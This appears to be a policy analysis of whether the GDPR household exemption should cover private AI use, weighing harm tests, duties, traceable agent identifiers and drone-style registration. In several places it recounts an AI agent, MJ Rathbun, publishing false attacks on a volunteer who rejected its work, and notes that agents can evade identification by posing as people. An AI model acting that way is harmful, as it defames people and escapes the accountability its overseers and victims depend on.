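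The harm test comes closest to capturing what is wrong with the profile. Van de Sloot's draft would require people to assess the likely harm before they start. He doubts they would, and expects them to invent a justification afterwards if nobody made them write the assessment down. It is also unclear whether distress counts as harm and who decides. More fundamentally, he argues that the test would undermine data-protection law, which applies to any use of personal data, even a blog post about the colour of a president's eyes. Privacy law under the European Convention on Human Rights, by contrast, generally requires a person to show that they have suffered harm.

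A published list could address the practical objection. Larger organisations already have to assess certain risky kinds of processing in advance, and the pending reform of the GDPR would have the EDPB draw up a single EU list of those kinds. Legislators could withdraw the exemption for a few items on such a list, for example continuous monitoring of one person. Users would then check the list instead of predicting harm, though somebody would have to keep it up to date.

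Van de Sloot finds the private-sphere test the most elegant. It fits the reasons for leaving homes alone, and the police and civil courts could still deal with any harm. He concedes that data can leave the private sphere with one click and that people do many public things from home. He rejects the stricter version, under which the source of the data also matters, for the same reason he criticises the Ryneš ruling.

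His list also includes abolishing the exemption, provided that people who handle small amounts of non-sensitive data are excused from most duties. The diary would not qualify, because it describes an illness. This is a serious flaw in the proposal, since nearly everyone who writes honestly about their family will eventually mention somebody's health.

### What would the pending GDPR reform change?

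The Commission proposed a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws in November 2025, but it does not appear to change the household exemption, Article 2(2)(c). The GDPR amendments begin at Article 4 both in the text that Germany commented on in March 2026, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), and in a compromise text from May by the Council of the EU (2026).

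The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and it probably also leaves the household exemption unchanged. Parliament could still propose a change. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported two weeks before the member states agreed that the camps in Parliament were far apart.

Germany wants to go further and take some activities out of the GDPR altogether. Its *German proposal for simplification of the GDPR* (2025) refers to a coalition agreement to discuss excluding non-commercial activities, small and medium-sized companies and low-risk processing. In its comments of March 2026, Germany narrowed this to "particular non-commercial activities", as far as EU and international law allow. Germany had little support from other member states. Agence Europe's *Germany is only member country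 determined to see European Commission reopen GDPR* reports that Slovenia strongly opposed relaxing the rules, particularly without an impact study, and that Finland considered the GDPR still relevant in its current form.

A general exclusion for non-commercial activities would be easy to apply, but it would cover much more than private life. Lindqvist's parish pages were non-commercial, and so, as far as anyone knows, was the "social experiment" in which the agent MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh in a post. The exclusion would have freed the person running that agent from any GDPR duty to correct or delete the post. It would also be hard to reconcile with the modernised Convention 108, which excludes only purely personal or household activities.

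Another part of the reform could make narrowing the exemption less effective. According to *AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy group noyb, the Council's text would make it automatically lawful to process personal data "in the context of AI". The group objects mainly to what large companies could do with this, but if its reading is right, a private user who lost the exemption might be able to rely on the same provision.

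### A few duties instead of all or none

At present, a private user has either all of a controller's duties or none. In 2013 the Working Party considered giving individuals a shorter list of duties. According to van de Sloot, they would have had to take light security measures, keep data accurate, have a legal ground for using it, be open about that use and respect some of the other person's rights. Some members of Parliament also suggested minimum standards for exempt activities. The Working Party saw merit in clear rules of this kind but preferred its five factors. It worried about the burden on individuals, about public authorities scrutinising private dealings, and about whether regulators could police such dealings at all.

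A list of duties for AI users could be shorter still. Urquhart and Chen sort a controller's duties under the GDPR into seven groups, including limits on collecting data and on sending it abroad. A private user could reasonably be responsible for small parts of two of these groups, namely keeping other people's data secure and correcting or deleting false statements on request.

The security duty is easier to defend, because it requires precautions users should want anyway. The diarist would encrypt her laptop and would not give an agent that reads emails from strangers unrestricted access to her diary. If the diary leaked, her sister could ask a court to decide whether the diarist had taken those precautions.

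The correction duty doesn't help a colleague who is unaware that the diarist's profile of him wrongly records a driving ban, because he won't know to ask her to correct it. Requiring her to tell him would solve this, but it would also force her to disclose private notes, which the exemption should prevent. As a compromise, the duty could start only when she shares the profile or her agent acts on it. By then, he is more likely to hear about it and has more reason to care.

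Household relationships complicate even simple duties. Urquhart and Chen imagine a student who moves out of a shared flat and asks a flatmate for the heating schedule that their smart thermostat has learned. They point out that the request would fail because the right to take one's data elsewhere covers only the raw data, not what the device inferred from it. Few flatmates would know that. But Urquhart and Chen also note that one person often controls a home's devices and accounts. A security duty might be most useful to a teenager or partner who controls neither.

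People could also use these duties to pursue a quarrel. The German government complains that people make access requests to collect information about third parties or to win concessions in other disputes. The Council of the EU's May draft would let a controller refuse a request, or charge for it, if the requester was abusing their rights for purposes other than protecting their data. Private users would need that protection at least as much as companies do, although they would have to show that the request was abusive.

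### Making agents traceable

Regulators could require AI agents that act on other people to carry an identifier that can be traced to a person. A right to correction is little use to people who can't find out who is running the agent. The AI governance researcher Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for AI systems in 2024, partly because people may not know whom to investigate after an incident or whom to contact to shut a system down. They thought identifiers were most justified for systems that make financial transactions or contact real people.

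An identifier need not display its owner's name. It could work like this:

1. The user proves their identity to an issuer, such as a bank or a government service.
2. The issuer gives the user's agent a digital credential that contains a number but no name.
3. The agent uses the credential to sign each message, post or purchase, and the recipient's software checks the signature.
4. Anyone harmed reports the number to the issuer, which forwards the complaint and can suspend the credential. It discloses the name only if a court orders it to.

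The EU's digital identity wallet, which member states are due to offer around the end of 2026, could help with the first two steps because it supports pseudonyms. Under the AI Act, companies are already expected to design agents that disclose that they are AI and whom they act for, but a stated name is much easier to fake than a signature would be.

The most serious objection is that this would weaken online anonymity. In 2007, South Korea introduced a broader rule requiring large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users from one company. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down the next year, finding no meaningful fall in illegal posts and noting that users had moved to foreign sites.

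A rule for agents could avoid some of these problems. It would leave people free to write anonymously themselves and could exempt agents whose owners approve each message. Websites would not need to collect identity documents, because the issuer would hold them. But the issuer's database could leak, and a dissident who uses an agent to publish would have good reason to distrust a government issuer.

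The other weakness is that an agent can evade identification by logging in to its owner's account and passing as a person, which websites cannot reliably detect. Websites could limit how often unsigned accounts post, which would slow an agent but hardly affect most people. A foreign website might not check at all. Identifiers would therefore catch careless owners more often than malicious ones. The person behind MJ Rathbun may have been careless, and an identifier would have let Shambaugh complain to them without learning their identity.

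### Registration and tests, as for drones

The most demanding option is to require people to register, pass a test or buy insurance before they use certain AI. In 2017 the European Parliament called for an EU register of advanced robots and compulsory insurance for some of them. Most later licensing proposals apply to companies that develop AI.

The EU's drone rules show how registration can work for private individuals. Since the end of 2020, they have applied to hobbyists as well as companies, and the requirements for ordinary low-risk flights depend mainly on the drone's weight.

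| Drone | Does the operator register? | Does the pilot take a test? |
|---|---|---|
| Under 250 g, without a camera | Usually not | No |
| Under 250 g, with a camera | Yes, unless the drone is a toy | No |
| 250 g to 900 g, in the standard class | Yes | Online, 40 questions |
| 900 g to 4 kg, flown near people | Yes | The online test, a further 30 questions and practical training |

Weight works well as a threshold for drones because it has a known relationship to injury. A drone's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. At 19 metres per second, the top speed of the lightest class, a 250 g drone carries about 45 joules and a 4 kg drone about 720. Operators must also register a drone under 250 g if it could transfer more than 80 joules to somebody it hits.

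The rule on cameras is meant to protect privacy rather than prevent injury. Even a very light drone can film into a garden, so its operator must register if it has a sensor that can capture personal data. Drones in the standard classes from 250 g upwards also broadcast their position and the operator's registration number. A bystander can read the number with a phone app, but only the authorities can look up the name, much as with the agent identifier described above.

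Insurance requirements are less common. EU law requires insurance only for drones of 20 kg or more, though many countries also require it for lighter ones. An equivalent rule for AI agents would have to wait until insurers had enough claims data to price the policies.

### What would play the part of weight?

A model's size, the obvious substitute for weight, is a poor guide to what the model can do. Qwen 3.8 27B nearly matches some far larger models on one index, so a registration threshold of 100 billion parameters would exempt its users but require registration from people whose models score barely higher on that index.

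Regulators could test capability directly, but they would face several problems that do not arise with a set of scales:

- a model can become more capable after its owner adds web search or fine-tunes it, whereas a drone's weight stays much the same;
- results depend on which test the regulator chooses;
- hobbyists publish thousands of modified models, and nobody could test them all;
- models improve so quickly that a threshold set for unusual users would soon cover most of them.

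Legislators sometimes change weight limits. In January 2026, the UK lowered the weight at which drone pilots need to take an online test from 250 g to 100 g. An AI capability threshold would need revising far more often, probably upwards, and each increase would mean deciding that some systems recently considered dangerous enough to require registration no longer were.

The larger problem is that capability does not predict harm very well. Someone can run a romance scam with any fluent model, while someone else may use the best model available to understand a diagnosis. The drone camera suggests a better threshold, which is what a device can do to other people. Regulators could require registration of AI agents that can publish, spend money or contact strangers without their owners' approval. A private chatbot would not need to be registered, however capable it was.

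A user can change an agent's permissions in seconds, so this threshold is easy to cross without noticing. Agent software could warn users when they cross it and offer a short test. It might cover how to stop the agent, what records to keep and why the agent should not combine a private diary with emails from strangers. A test probably would not change anyone's behaviour for long, but it would make it harder for users to say they had not known the risks.

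The drone rules also cover home-built drones, which generally have to stay at least 150 metres from residential areas if they weigh 250 g or more. The equivalent rule for a home-built agent would let it work freely on its owner's files but not on the public internet, unless it had an identifier.

### How far could a regulator go into a home?

Any rule about what happens on a private computer raises the question of how an authority would check compliance. The GDPR lets regulators enter a controller's premises and inspect equipment, but they have to follow national procedure. In the UK, for example, the Information Commissioner needs a judge's warrant to force entry. The power also applies only if the person is a controller, which may be what the regulator is trying to find out.

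In Europe, the right to respect for private life and the home limits searches even when the authorities have a warrant. In *Buck v. Germany* (2005), the authorities had searched a man's home and business premises to find out who had been driving a speeding car. The European Court of Human Rights found the search disproportionate to such a minor offence. Failing to correct a private profile or register an agent would probably be minor too, so regulators could rarely justify a search for either.

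American law also restricts looking into a home from outside. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents used a thermal imager to detect the heat from lamps a man was using to grow cannabis. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, even though the agents stayed outside. A similar device could detect a hot graphics card but would not show whether the card was running a language model or a game.

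Regulators also lack the staff to monitor private homes. Van de Sloot expects that if legislators abolished the household exemption, regulators would mostly ignore private homes and the gap between law and practice would grow. A rule that almost nobody enforces can still be harmful, because an angry neighbour or a hostile official can use it against a particular person.

Some American legislators want to limit such rules in advance. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which became law in April 2025, protects the private ownership and use of computing resources for lawful purposes. Any state restriction must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Such interests include dealing with fraud and protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes.

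A Montana rule that required people to register a graphics card or a capable model would probably fail that test, because most owners do nothing harmful with either. A rule that required an identifier for agents that contact strangers would have a better chance, because it is closer to the fraud example and leaves private use alone. The Act is an ordinary state law, so a later legislature could repeal it, and it cannot override federal law.

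### Comparing the options

The table lists registration by capability separately from registration by what an agent can do, because the choice between them matters more than whether to have a register.

| Option | Harm reached | Timing | Detectable without searching homes? | Burden on harmless users | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on the exemption | Little beyond current law | Before use, if people read it | Only what users publish or leak | Very low | Very easy to ignore |
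| Exemption based on likely harm | Secret profiles, at least on paper | Mostly after a complaint | Rarely, for private files | Moderate, because users must judge their own conduct | Easy |
| Security and correction duties | Leaks and false statements | Mostly after a leak or a complaint | Only once something gets out | Low | Easy |
| Identifier for agents | Unapproved messages, posts and purchases | Soon after the act | Yes, where websites check | Low, except for people who need anonymity | Moderate, by posing as a person |
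| Registration by what an agent can do | Careless use of public agents | Before use | Partly, through the agent's public activity | Moderate | Moderate |
| Registration by capability | Anything people do with strong models | Before use | Hardly ever | High | Easy, with an anonymous download |

The options that could apply to a secret profile are the hardest to enforce without entering homes. Agents are different because they can affect other people only by acting beyond the user's computer, and those people can see what reaches them.

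### Two cases

A man asks a local model about his chest pains and gives it his father's medical history, since heart disease can run in families. Nobody else sees the conversation. His own symptoms raise no data-protection problem, but his father's history is sensitive personal data about somebody else.

Guidance would confirm that the household exemption covers a man who uses his father's health data to ask an AI model about a possible heart attack. An exemption based on likely harm would suit him less well, because he would first have to decide whether using the data could harm his father. A private-sphere test would exempt him, and a security duty would only require him to protect his laptop. He would not need an agent identifier, because the model doesn't contact anyone.

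Registration based on a model's capability treats him worst, because a better model is more likely to give him a useful answer and the rule would burden him for choosing the safer tool. It would also create an official record that he runs such a model. That might not bother him, but it could deter a woman asking about injuries from a violent partner. Registration based on what an agent can do would not affect either of them.

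In the second case, someone in the EU gives an agent a public account and tells it to fix software, write a blog and not ask questions. The agent then publishes false claims about a volunteer who rejected its work, much as MJ Rathbun did.

Guidance would add nothing, because a public blog already falls outside the household exemption. An exemption based on personal purpose might make matters worse by letting the person running the agent argue that the project was only a hobby. A duty to correct errors would give the volunteer a clear right, but he would not know whom to ask if the blog was anonymous. An identifier for the agent would solve that problem within hours if the hosting site checked it, because the issuer could forward his complaint and suspend the agent's credential if nobody replied.

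Registration could help earlier, because the owner would have had to learn how to review and stop the agent before it received permission to publish. That would have given an owner who had never thought about what the agent might write at least one reason to do so before it wrote anything. Someone who planned to attack the volunteer would skip registration or post under a human name, and the police or a civil court would have to deal with that person as they do now.
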